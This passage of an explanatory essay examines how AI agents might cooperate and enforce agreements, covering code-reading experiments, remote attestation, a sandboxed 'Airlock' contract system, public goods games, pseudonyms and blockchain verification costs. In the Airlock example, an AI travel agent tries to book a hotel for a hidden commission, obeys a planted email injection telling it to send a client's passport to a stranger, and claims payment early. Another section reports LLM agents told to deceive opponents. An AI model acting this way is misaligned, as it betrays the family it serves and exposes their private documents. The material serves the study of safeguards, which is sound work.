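| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The small effect of scrambling suggests that the better models followed the logic of the code. Newer models would probably score higher, but the best of these still misjudged about one program in eight, even though nobody had written the programs to deceive them. The models also had an easier task than a player, who must predict how another program will behave towards the player's own.

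In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents saw the other's program from the stage before, then submitted a program that played ten rounds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game of collecting coins on a grid, where taking a coin of the other player's colour deducts 2 points from that player's score.

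The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to those that tried to exploit them. But the programs made little lasting use of each other's code, analysing it most in the first stage and then relying increasingly on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. The experiment is therefore better evidence for cooperation through repeated play than for commitment through code.

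Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the payoffs to calculate which type of agent would spread through a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers took over. Readable code did not guarantee a cooperative result in either game.

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much simple programs could learn about each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. More transparency increased both how much cooperation equilibria could sustain and how much evolved. They see this as a possible danger, because agents meant to check one another should not be able to collude.

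### Is the code on display the code that acts?

In these experiments, the organiser runs the programs that the players submit. Outside such experiments, D's owner could publish a cooperative program and run a different one. Remote attestation is meant to prevent this. The processor in D's machine computes a digital fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip. A can then check the signature against the manufacturer's records and compare the fingerprint with that of the published code.

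The signature is reliable only if the key stays secret. In 2025, several teams of security researchers attacked Intel and AMD processors by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory, and some extracted the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can produce a validly signed but false statement about what software the machine is running. These attacks require physical access to the machine, which most strangers lack but the hosting company has. If D's owner runs D on its own server, the owner is both the party A needs protection from and the one best placed to carry out the attack.

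Even a genuine attestation shows which program is running, but not what it will do. If the program is short, a reader can work that out from the code. But an AI agent built on a language model is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible. Running the network shows what it does with one input, but an agent that reads emails and web pages will meet inputs that nobody can list beforehand. Owners may also refuse to reveal the weights. Duclaux and colleagues observe that outsiders can often only send a model questions, or may know little more than which company made it.

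An agent can avoid this problem by writing a short program and letting that program act for it, as the Kimi K2 agents did. The other agents then need to understand the program but not its author. This suits a single well-defined choice better than a job that takes weeks and requires judgement.

### Checking each action instead of the agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* lets the agent choose its actions but requires a proof that each one keeps within the contract. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can act on the outside world only through a few tools. Whenever the agent tries to use one, the Airlock checks the proof and either performs the action or returns the reason for refusing. The agent has to find the proof itself, which can be hard, but checking it is easy.

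The paper's main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has these terms:

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Budget | Commitments never exceed 2,000 EUR, including fees |
| Passport | The agent may send it only to the designated consulate |
| Hotels | Each needs a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
| Agency's payment | The Airlock holds 300 EUR in escrow, separate from the budget |
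| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights and a granted visa |
| End without success | The family gets the escrow back if the consulate refuses the visa or after 30 days |

No formula can decide whether a hotel is good, so when the parties sign, they agree on an AI model and a prompt that will rate hotels from photographs and reviews. The Airlock also holds the passport, so the agent never sees its contents.

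The paper then describes an agent that tries to cheat. It wants to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. It then books the Hotel Aurora, rated 8, for 900 EUR. Later it opens an email with a planted instruction to send the passport to a stranger's address, and it tries to obey. The Airlock blocks this because the stranger is not the consulate, without needing to detect the trick or work out the agent's motives. When the agent claims its payment before the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock rejects the claim. Once the bookings and the visa are in place, the agent can prove the goal, and the agency receives its 300 EUR.

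The budget limits the agent's total spending without anyone having to set a limit for each night. After committing 900 EUR, the agent can divide the remaining 1,100 EUR between the other two nights as it likes, but it could not prove that a booking for 1,200 EUR stays within the contract.

For each request, the Airlock itself writes down the statement that the agent must prove. Let s be the state of the records before the action, and let D(s, s′) mean that the action could lead to state s′ at any moment while it runs. Let C(s′) mean that s′ satisfies the terms. The core of the statement is

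for every s′: if D(s, s′), then C(s′).

This must hold for every starting state that fits what the agent can see, because the Airlock may be hiding information from the agent. The proof must also allow for changes that happen while the Airlock is checking it, such as new mail arriving. A second condition is that D allows at least one result, because otherwise an action with no modelled result would pass automatically.

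### What the proof guarantees and what it assumes

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves that, under its assumptions, the terms hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests, even if the agent is malicious or under someone else's control. The agency can collect the escrow only if the goal has been met. Either the payment or the procedure for ending the contract begins by the deadline. The proofs come with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

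None of these guarantees depends on the agent's good intentions, but the parties still have to trust several other things.

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The Airlock runs as designed and leaves the agent no other way to act on what the contract protects.
- The description of each tool covers everything that the tool might do. If a hotel can add a fee that the description leaves out, the trip can go over budget even though every proof was valid.
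- The records match the world. A booking that a hotel has since cancelled may still appear as confirmed.
- The terms express what the family wants. A hotel could write its description to impress the rating model, and contracts leave things out in other ways too.

The family and the agency use remote attestation to check that the Airlock runs the published software. According to the paper, anyone can host the Airlock because this check doesn't depend on who the host is. The attacks of 2025 weaken that argument, since a host with access to the hardware might forge the attestation. The parties could choose a host they both trust, but they would then be relying on an institution again.

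There is also little evidence yet about how well the system would work in practice. The paper does not measure whether agents can find the necessary proofs in time and with a reasonable amount of computation, and an agent that cannot find a proof cannot act, even if the action is harmless. Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi cover only one agent under one contract in this paper and leave several agents with shared resources to a second. Their guarantees therefore do not yet extend to the four-agent public goods game.

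### Preventing a breach instead of punishing it

The Airlock prevents the agent from booking the Belvedere rather than punishing it for trying, so nobody has to discover a booking, decide on a penalty or collect one. The family also does not need to estimate what the agency might gain by cheating, as it would if it relied on a deposit. Prevention is especially valuable where money cannot repair the damage. For example, taking the agency's deposit would not retrieve a copy of the passport that a stranger had already received.

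Where prevention works, nobody has to punish, so second-order free riders can't leave the punishing to others. But someone still has to write the terms, describe the tools and run the Airlock, and the agent has to prove every action, even if it would never have cheated. This work maintains the means of enforcement, as the fees for a punishment pool do.

Prevention also works better against forbidden actions than against failures to act. If the agency's agent does nothing for 30 days, it breaks none of the terms, and the family gets its 300 EUR back but has no trip. Defection in the public goods game is also a failure to act, because the defector keeps its money. An Airlock could prevent it only by holding each agent's 10 units from the start and paying them into the pot itself, which is a form of escrow.

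If one of the assumptions fails, the parties have to fall back on compensation. The paper suggests deposits or insurance but leaves their design open. A hotel that charges a hidden fee has already taken the money, so the family needs evidence of what happened and someone able to make the hotel pay. The Airlock also restrains only agents whose owners agree to put them in it. If a travel agency declines, it has broken no contract, and the family can only look for another agency.

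## Would agents join, and would joiners spread?

A travel agency that refuses to put its agent in the Airlock risks losing a customer. But in the public goods game, an agent can do better by refusing to join the contract, because it still receives its share of the pot.

Suppose a contract binds its members to contribute their 10 units. If A, B and C sign and D doesn't, each member gains 2 and D gains 12. If D signed too, the other three would each gain 6, but D's own gain would fall from 12 to 6, so it stays out.

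The contract can remove this option by taking effect only if all four agents sign. If D refuses, everyone gets 0, including D. If D signs, it gets 6. The same is true of A, B and C, so each agent is pivotal, meaning that its signature decides whether there is a contract.

This works only if D believes the others will give up when it refuses. Once the four-way contract lapses, A, B and C can still gain 2 each by signing a three-way contract, and a new contract is easy to write. If D expects them to do so, it refuses the first contract and collects 12 under the second. The other three could promise never to sign a smaller contract, but they would need a further contract to make that promise credible, and each of them would have to join it.

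### Who joins, in theory and in the laboratory

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) studied this problem in a three-stage game. Players first announce whether they are willing to join an organisation that punishes members who do not contribute everything they have. Those who are willing then learn how many they are and vote on whether to set it up, which requires a unanimous vote. Finally, everyone plays the public goods game, in which the organisation can punish only its members.

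An organisation makes its members better off only if it reaches a minimum size, which is three in our game. Kosfeld and colleagues prove that an organisation of that size or larger can form in equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for no organisation to form, because a player who expects the others to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. If players care only about money and each player's choice must be strictly better than the alternatives, the organisation has exactly the minimum size. In our game, this means that three agents join and the fourth free-rides on them.

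The experiment, run at the University of Amsterdam, turned out differently. Students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, and each received 20 points per round. The organisation cost its members 2 points in total and automatically committed them to contributing all their points. In one version, each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every player, as in our example. In the other it returned 0.65, which lowers the organisation's minimum size to two. The table shows how often the willing players then set up the organisation.

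| Players willing to join | Set up, return of 0.4 | Set up, return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

With a return of 0.4, organisations formed in 43 percent of rounds, and 79 of the 95 that formed included all four players. In the last five rounds, groups whose members were all willing to join formed an organisation 94 percent of the time. Being able to form organisations raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points. With a return of 0.65, contributions rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could have arisen by chance.

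The 23 percent acceptance rate for three willing players overstates how many individuals objected, since one refusal blocked the organisation. If the votes were independent, each player accepted about 61 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent when all four were willing. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this still large difference to a dislike of unfairness. In a three-member organisation, if the outsider contributed nothing, each member ended the round with 23.3 points and the outsider with 44. Members would have preferred no organisation, with 20 points for everyone, if they minded each point of that gap even a sixth as much as losing a point of their own.

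Because the groups stayed together, players could also have had a strategic reason to refuse. A player who gives up 3.3 points now may get the outsider to join in later rounds, when each member earns 31.5 points under full membership. The experiment does not separate this motive from fairness. An AI agent that only maximises its payoff would refuse a three-way contract for the strategic reason but not out of fairness, and it has no strategic reason to refuse when the agents will not meet again.

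### Larger and open groups

Suppose 100 agents play the same game, with the pot still multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. A contract now needs at least 63 members to benefit them. With 63, each member gains 0.08, while each of the 37 outsiders gains 10.08. An outsider that joined would contribute 10 and get back 0.16 from that contribution.

Agents may also fail to agree on who gets to stay outside. Suppose that four agents decide at the same moment whether to sign, and that the contract takes effect with three or more signatures. In one equilibrium, each agent signs with probability one half. Signing then gives an agent a 3/8 chance of supplying the needed third signature and gaining 2 units, and a 1/8 chance of giving up the 6 extra units it would have had as an outsider, so it has the same expected payoff either way. The contract takes effect only 31 percent of the time. With eight agents,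 of whom at least six must sign, each signs with probability 0.41 and the contract takes effect 5 percent of the time. In a related model, *The Possibility of Cooperation in an n-Person Prisoners' Dilemma with Institutional Arrangements* (Okada, 1993) found that the probability of each individual taking part in negotiations falls steadily towards zero as the group grows.

A unanimity clause removes the temptation to stay outside, but a single missing signature then keeps the contract from taking effect. If each agent signs with probability 0.99, allowing for crashes and misunderstandings, all the signatures are collected 96 percent of the time with four agents, 37 percent with 100, and about once in 23,000 attempts with 1,000. In an open population, nobody can list the agents whose signatures the clause requires. An agent that arrives after the contract takes effect receives a full share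 of the benefits without being bound by it.

It is easier to get agents to join when members can exclude outsiders from the benefits. For example, a marketplace can admit only agents that have paid a deposit, so an agent that refuses to pay one can't trade there. Many dealings between AI agents are private exchanges that can be restricted in this way. The dilemma remains for goods that everyone enjoys, such as a network free of spam, because agents benefit from them whether or not they join.

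### Paying to set up a commitment

Some agents may be willing to join and keep an agreement but not to pay for arranging it. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues have included such agents in evolutionary models of commitment, in which players arrange an agreement before they play and a player who breaks it pays compensation. For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma might have payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, with a cost of 0.4 for arranging a binding agreement. Proposers offer an agreement to everybody they meet, and two proposers split the cost. Accepters never offer one, but they accept and keep any agreement that someone else pays for. Without an agreement, both types defect.

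| | Against a proposer | Against an accepter |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer earns | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Accepter earns | 2 | 1 |

Accepters are second-order free riders, and they earn more than proposers as long as proposers are common. But when two accepters meet, neither arranges an agreement and each earns only 1. The two types do equally well when three quarters of the population are proposers, and at that point about 94 percent of encounters are cooperative. Accepters cannot take over, unlike the free riders who destroy Perc's punishment pool, because each accepter directly loses out whenever neither side arranges an agreement.

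*Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) studies how an institution should spend a limited budget to encourage commitments. Before a single Prisoner's Dilemma, each player accepts or declines a commitment to cooperate. The commitment forms only if both accept, and they then split a fee. The institution has a budget u per player. It spends a part j on rewarding players who accept, even if their partner declines, and the rest on either rewarding players who keep a commitment or punishing those who break one.

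With the payoffs above, plus 3 for defecting against a cooperator, breaking a commitment gains 1 unit. Reward and punishment both prevent this if

u − j > 1.

Punishing breaches and rewarding compliance differ in how attractive they make joining. Two players who decline earn 1 each. Two who join and cooperate each earn 2 − fee/2 + j if the institution punishes breaches, but 2 − fee/2 + u if it rewards compliance, so the reward can make up for a higher fee. Consistent with this, Han finds that rewarding compliance promotes cooperation better than punishing breaches when the budget is large enough.

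The reward for joining matters most while committed players are rare. Among players who always decline, a willing player never finds a partner and earns 1, the same as everyone else. With a joining reward of j, it earns 1 + j and can spread. A player that intends to break its commitments can spread the same way, so the institution must keep more than 1 unit for enforcement. If u is 2, it can spend less than half of its budget on joining. Han calculates that dividing the budget this way can raise cooperation significantly under both reward and punishment.

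Occasional mistakes about whether to join also help. If everyone always commits, it never matters how a player would behave without a commitment, so players who would cooperate without one can multiply by chance. Mistakes leave some pairs without a commitment, and in those pairs a player who defects does better than one who cooperates. The only cooperative strategy Han found to be stable accepts commitments, keeps them, and defects when there is none.

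Han's ranking of reward above punishment does not carry over directly to deposits. In the model, the institution spends one unit to take one unit from a violator, whereas a smart contract already holds the violator's money. The contract would also have to pay a reward every time an agent behaved well. The case for subsidising early joiners is stronger, though someone has to fund the subsidy.

Early joiners are at a greater disadvantage when they have to pay without knowing whether others will follow. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, model this in very large populations. If the punishment fund also fines non-payers, a population in which everyone pays into it is stable, but a few payers cannot spread, even if players may sit the game out. They can spread if players can also contribute to a reward fund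 that gives a bonus to those who pay for punishment. Contributors to the reward fund spread first, then those who pay for punishment replace them, and the reward fund disappears. A contract with a minimum number of signatures gives early joiners some of the same protection, because it returns their deposits if too few others sign. They lose only the transaction fee and the use of their money in the meantime.

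### Punishing before there is a rule

A pool that fines non-payers also raises a question of legitimacy, because its first members punish others for breaking a rule those others never accepted. *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2014) suggests that such a rule could begin with preemptive punishment, a penalty imposed before the rule exists.

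1. A determined punisher picks an outcast who has done nothing wrong and cannot hit back.
2. Onlookers reason backwards. They know that bad people get punished, so they conclude that this person must have been bad.
3. They look for what was bad about the person and settle on the failure to contribute.
4. From then on they treat contributing as a duty, and the pool can fine those who neglect it.

The second step is a logical error, which Sasaki and colleagues link to a human tendency to confuse "if A, then B" with "if B, then A". They offer this account as a conjecture, without equations or experiments. Applying it to AI agents would also require evidence that they make the same error and draw the same lesson from it. A smart contract states its rule openly, so nobody has to infer it from what happens to a victim. But the contract has no authority over agents that did not sign it, and anyone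 who takes money from them to establish a rule is attacking them.

### How would AI agents be selected?

In both Han's model and the 2015 model of reward funds, strategies spread because players imitate others who earn more. AI agents could change in several ways, and these might not all favour the same behaviour.

- Developers can copy the code or instructions of an agent that earns well. This is closest to imitation in the models.
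- Users can switch to another agent. They see what their own agent earned, so one that stayed outside a contract and made 12 looks better than a member that made 2. They may also choose by price or convenience, which have nothing to do with the game.
- Developers can retrain a model towards behaviour that scored well. If the score is the owner's profit on each job, training favours outsiders in the four-agent game. A score that included the other agents' profits would favour members.
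- An owner can replace one version with another in thousands of places at once.

Replacement on that scale breaks the usual assumption that a new strategy starts with a single player, and it can make cooperation easier. In the game with 100 agents, a company that owns 63 of them gains by having them all contribute, even without a contract, because it receives 63 percent of a pot that has grown by 60 percent. But the company can also withdraw all 63 in one update.

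The students in Amsterdam made real decisions about joining. Han's results and those on reward funds are calculated from assumed payoffs and an assumed imitation rule, so they show which agents would spread if selection worked that way. They don't show whether users and developers actually select agents this way, which is an empirical question.

### Starting again under a new name

An agent with a bad reputation can open a new account and start again. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much this harms everyone else. Their players meet at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the history of each name, but not who is behind it. Some players leave after every round, and the same number of newcomers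 replace them.

Players with permanent names can keep cooperation going by defecting against anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. If players can change names freely, however, one can defect, collect a payoff of 2 and return as an apparent newcomer. One remedy is for everyone to stop cooperating after any defection, but then a single mistake or malicious player ends cooperation for the whole population.

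A sturdier remedy is to make newcomers pay their dues. A newcomer has to cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against it. A good name then becomes worth keeping, because anyone who abandons it has to pay again. But when an established player exploits a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 compared with mutual cooperation and the other gains only 1, so each such meeting wastes a unit. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round, the average payoff per round is about

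1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 under permanent names. When players stay for ten rounds on average, the loss is about 5 percent; when they stay for five, it is 11 percent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better in a large population in which players sometimes make mistakes. Cheap names are therefore most harmful where agents come and go quickly, and many AI agents exist only for a single job.

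An entry fee can replace the dues, and the fee itself wastes nothing because the money can go back to the players. But the same fee takes less payoff from the rich than from the poor. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a unit of money is worth one unit of payoff to the poor but a hundredth of a unit to the rich. Defecting once gains 1 unit of payoff, so a fee has to reach 100 to deter the rich. The poor expect to earn only 10 over their whole stay, so any fee above 10 keeps them out.

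### Newcomers without money

A deposit burdens an honest agent less than a fee does because the agent normally gets it back. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees for the internet of 2001 because a deposit needs a central authority to judge who has misbehaved. A smart contract could do part of that job. But a newcomer still needs the money at the start, and forfeiture can't punish an agent that has no assets.

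Suppose an honest newcomer owns 10 units and its contribution to the public good is work done outside the blockchain, so the contract cannot hold it in escrow. An agent that defects gains 0.6 units for each unit it withholds. If the contract convicts 90 percent of defectors and 10 percent of honest agents, as in the earlier example, a deposit deters defection only if 0.8 times the deposit exceeds 0.6 times the contribution. The newcomer must lock up about 4.3 of its 10 units, which leaves about 5.7 to contribute. If the other three agents are also honest and own 10 units each, the deposit requirement reduces each agent's gain from 6 units to about 3.4.

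Newcomers without savings can borrow only if lenders trust them, so reputation matters again. Schneider and Taudien (2024), in *Credit and Anonymity*, study borrowers who have no collateral and can open new accounts at will. Credit is still possible if new accounts can borrow very little, repayment gradually raises the limit, and lenders never again lend to an account that has defaulted. Lenders cannot tell an honest newcomer from a defaulter with a fresh account, so both face the low limit. Lenders also have to turn down larger loans that newcomers would repay, because if every lender granted them, a good record would be worth nothing and credit would collapse. Being strict with newcomers is itself a public good, and each lender would do better to leave it to the others.

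Schneider and Taudien also consider charging for accounts. If an authority sets the fee well and shares out the proceeds, borrowers can get more credit at every stage of their reputation than under the best reputation system. But free accounts are open to those who cannot afford the fee.

Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary checks each person's true identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each marketplace or forum. It uses a blind signature, a cryptographic technique that prevents it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Players cooperate with certified newcomers and defect against anyone without a certificate. A cheat therefore cannot escape its record by taking a new pseudonym, and honest newcomers pay neither dues nor a deposit. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) proposes a similar combination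 of private credentials and lasting reputations for online discussion.

For AI agents, the intermediary would have to certify the owner, because anyone can copy a program and give each copy a new name. An owner's agents would then share one record, and a fault in one would count against all of them. The owner could also put up deposits for agents that have no money of their own. But companies can be cheap to create too, so the intermediary would have to check who controls a new company before certifying it. Otherwise, one person could get many separate records by creating many companies.

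## Who pays for the enforcers, and who chooses them?

Someone has to pay the intermediary that certifies owners and everyone else who keeps a contract running. When A fined D, A paid 1 unit immediately. With a deposit contract, the agents and the blockchain's other users pay several smaller costs instead.

| Cost | When it arises | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction fees | Whenever someone uses the contract | The agent that sends the transaction |
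| Validators' rewards | With every block | Users, through fees, and holders of the currency, through newly issued coins |
| Capital in deposits | As long as the money stays locked | The agent that posts the deposit |
| Checking and audits | Whenever someone checks a claim | The checker, unless users pay for it |

Of all these, only the fee for reporting a defector depends on there being one. The rest resemble the fee for a punishment pool.

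### Many deposits at once

The interest on a single deposit is negligible, but an agent may have many contracts running at once. If it does one job an hour, day and night, and each contract holds a deposit of 7.5 units for a week so that the client has time to complain, the agent has 168 deposits locked up at any moment, or 1,260 units in all. At 5 percent a year, the interest comes to 63 units a year, which is still only about 0.007 units per job.

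Finding the 1,260 units is harder. A newcomer with 10 units can post only one deposit at a time, so it does one job a week, although it could do 168. Cutting the complaint period to a day would reduce the locked capital to 180 units, but clients would have less time to find faults. A single deposit of 7.5 units for all the jobs would be too small to deter cheating, because an agent could gain 168 × 6 = 1,008 units by cheating on a whole week's work.

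### The verifier's dilemma

Interest is a small and predictable cost. Checking is a bigger problem, because the people who are supposed to do it may have no reason to. Loi Luu and colleagues called this the verifier's dilemma in 2015. Ethereum's miners were supposed to rerun every smart contract in a new block before building on it. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains that rerunning the contracts delays a miner in the race for the next block, so a miner may prefer to skip the check and risk building on an invalid block. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017), Teutsch and Reitwießner blame the dilemma for a split in the Bitcoin record in July 2015.

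The problem is easiest to quantify for an optimistic rollup, a system that moves computation off a blockchain to save money. A proposer runs the computation and posts the result on the blockchain with a deposit. The contract accepts the result unless someone proves it wrong within a set period. One diligent checker is enough to protect everyone, and a checker who exposes a false result collects the proposer's deposit.

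Let k be the cost of checking one result and R the reward for catching a false one. If a fraction x of results are false, a check earns xR on average, so checking is worthwhile only if

x ≥ k/R.

If a check costs k = 0.1 and finding a false result earns R = 10, checking breaks even when 1 percent of results are false. If 0.5 percent are false, a check earns 0.05 on average, less than it costs, so checkers stop, cheating becomes safe and its rate climbs. If 2 percent are false, everyone checks and cheats lose their deposits, so the rate falls. In equilibrium, 1 percent of results are false.

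Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, also work out how often the checker checks. If an undetected cheat gains U and the deposit is R, a proposer is indifferent between cheating and honesty when the probability of a check is U/(R + U). For a gain of 6, as in our public goods game, that is 37.5 percent. About 0.6 percent of all results are then false but accepted. Raising the deposit to 100 reduces the share of false results to 0.1 percent, but the checker then checks less than 6 percent of the time, so most of the remaining cheats succeed.

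*It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) proves that no system of rewards and penalties can produce an equilibrium in which the prover is always honest and the verifiers always check. The proof assumes that checking costs something, that verifiers can report only "success" or "fail", and that honest work always passes. If the prover is always honest, a verifier does better to report "success" without checking. *opML* (2024), a proposal for running machine-learning models for smart contracts, describes a worse case, in which a submitter cheats at random, at a rate just below the threshold that makes checking worthwhile. In our example, a rational verifier would never check a program that cheated in 0.9 percent of cases.

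In Mamageishvili and Felten's model with a single checker, users still lose less per result, on average, than one check would cost. In our example they lose 0.0375 units, compared with 0.1 for a check. These losses are rare, but a single false result could empty a rollup that holds a billion dollars.

### Lazy checkers and second-order free riders

A lazy checker looks like a second-order free rider, because both cooperate but avoid the burden of enforcement. Both are hard to spot while nobody cheats. Lee (2025) notes in *Looking for Attention* that a validator can stay online and appear active without checking anything.

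But the two problems have different causes. In the four-agent game, C can see that D defected and leaves the fine to A and B. A bounty of more than 1 unit for fining D would solve this, because C would then gain by helping. The verifier's dilemma arises even with a bounty, because a checker has to do the work of checking before it knows whether there is anything to find. *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, on an Ethereum research forum, says, "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." The dilemma also arises with only one checker, who has nobody to leave the work to.

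Second-order free riders can drive out punishers completely, after which defection takes over. With lazy checkers, however, more cheating makes checking profitable again, so the rate of cheating stays near k/R.

When there are several checkers, free riding makes the dilemma worse. Mamageishvili and Felten calculate an example in which a check costs 1 dollar, the proposer's deposit is 1 million dollars and a successful cheat gains 1 billion. A single checker checks 99.9 percent of the time. With twelve checkers, each checks only 44 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one does is still 99.9 percent. But the checkers share the reward, so checking pays only if false results are more common. The rate of cheating therefore rises from about 0.9 to 5.3 per million results. Extra checkers are useful mainly as a reserve for when others go offline.

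### Planted errors, paid watchers and random tests

Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, TrueBit, plants errors for verifiers to find. In about one of every thousand tasks, the protocol requires the agent doing the computation to submit a wrong answer, and pays it for doing so. Verifiers cannot tell which tasks these are, and one who reports a planted error wins a jackpot. If a check costs 0.1, the jackpot has to be at least 100 to cover the average cost of checking, and more if several verifiers share it.

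The people who order computations pay the enforcers through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the task. The jackpot for reporting a wrong answer also encourages fraud. With a deposit of 10 and a jackpot of 1,000, an agent could submit a wrong answer, report it under a second name and keep the difference, so deposits have to exceed the expected jackpot.

Planted errors give lazy verifiers a reason to check, but someone must still judge the verifiers' reports. Zhao and colleagues point out that judging a report can take as much work as the original check, for instance when the check involves repeating part of a machine-learning model's training. Adding a second layer of verifiers to check the first brings back the regress in which somebody has to fine those who do not fine. Zhao and colleagues combine planted errors with payments that depend on how each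 verifier's report compares with the others' reports. If the others are honest, the same condition as in the digital court, a verifier does best to check and report truthfully, and one that guesses cannot expect to earn anything.

Mamageishvili and Felten's scheme pays watchers even when nothing is wrong. After each result, a watcher has to post an answer only if a number calculated from the result and a secret key falls below a threshold. It cannot know whether it has to answer until it has done the computation. For example, a watcher might have to answer 2 percent of the time, earn 5 units each time after fees, and lose a stake of 10 units if it fails to answer.

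| | Diligent watcher | Lazy watcher |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay per result | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cost of checking | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average loss of stake | 0 | 0.2 |
| Net | 0 | −0.2 |

With slightly higher pay to cover the interest on its stake, a watcher will take the job and check every result, so cheating is no longer profitable. Users now spend at least 0.1 units per result on each watcher, which is more than the 0.0375 they lost on average to cheats when nobody paid for checking. The extra money insures them against a rare but ruinous loss. A rollup can collect it through a charge on every transaction, so nobody can use the system and leave others to pay.

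In Lee's design, a smart contract occasionally tests a randomly chosen validator directly after a proposer posts a result. The result includes a digital fingerprint of the rollup's records, and the validator must quickly supply the two numbers that combine to produce it. Lee finds that penalties below 1,000 dollars and tests in fewer than 1 percent of rounds can be enough to keep validators attentive and proposers honest. For example, with ten validators, a test in 1 percent of rounds and a penalty of 1,000 dollars, an idle validator loses an average of 1 dollar a round.

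This is much cheaper than jackpots, but penalties alone don't give anyone a reason to become a validator. Also, the test only shows that a validator has the right numbers. A lazy validator could get them from a colleague who did the work, and the group would then depend on that colleague.

### What it costs to protect the record

All these schemes assume that the underlying blockchain records challenges and penalties correctly. In *Trust at Scale*, Budish (2024) asks what it costs to ensure this when anyone can join anonymously and no court enforces the rules.

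1. People join as miners or validators as long as it pays, so in equilibrium their costs per block are about equal to their rewards.
2. Someone who controls a majority of the computing power or stake can rewrite recent records, for instance to take back a payment after receiving the goods. Unless the attacker suffers some later loss, the attack costs only about as much as the honest participants spend while it lasts.
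3. To make attacks unprofitable, this spending must exceed what an attacker could gain. The recurring rewards must therefore be large relative to a one-off gain.

In Budish's base case for Bitcoin, the reward for each block has to exceed 5 percent of the gain from an attack. Miners have recently received about 250,000 dollars per block, which on this calculation deters only attacks worth less than 5 million dollars. Deterring an attack worth 1 billion would require rewards of 50 million dollars every ten minutes, or 2.6 trillion a year. For an attack worth 40 billion, the annual cost would equal the output of the world economy.

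Budish compares this to protecting a bank only with guards. An ordinary bank has a few guards, but the police and the threat of prison also deter robbers. The same police force and courts protect many banks, and the threat of prison costs little when nobody commits a robbery. If guards are the only protection, the bank must always employ enough of them to outmatch any robber, and it needs twice as many if it has twice as much money in the vault.

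The main reply is that an attacker can lose much more than the running costs. *A Memo on the Proof-of-Stake Mechanism* (Gui, Hortaçsu and Tudón, 2018) made this point in response to an early version of Budish's paper. At 5 percent interest, holding a stake of 1,000 units for a week costs about 1 unit. If the blockchain confiscates an attacking validator's stake, the attack costs 1,000 units.

Budish accepts the logic and calculates that if attackers on Bitcoin lost the value of their machines, the annual cost of deterring a billion-dollar attack would fall from 2.6 trillion dollars to about 1 billion. Bitcoin cannot confiscate machines, but Ethereum can slash validators' stake. Validators holding two thirds of the stake must approve each block, so if two conflicting blocks both win approval, validators holding at least a third of the stake must have voted for both. To put a billion dollars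 at risk, validators would need a total stake of 3 billion. At 5 percent interest, they would want 150 million dollars a year for locking it up, plus their running costs.

Slashing thus reduces most of the recurring cost to interest on locked capital, as long as the software can take the stake before the attacker withdraws it. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) proves that this is possible only if the attacker is not too large and the network is reliable. *STAKESURE* (2024) also points out that existing systems burn the confiscated money, so the people harmed by the attack get nothing.

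### Choosing enforcers by stake, by appointment or by lot

A blockchain open to everyone cannot give each account one vote, because anyone can create thousands of accounts. Proof of stake instead bases votes on the amount of money staked, so control goes to those with the largest stakes, including services that stake money for many customers.

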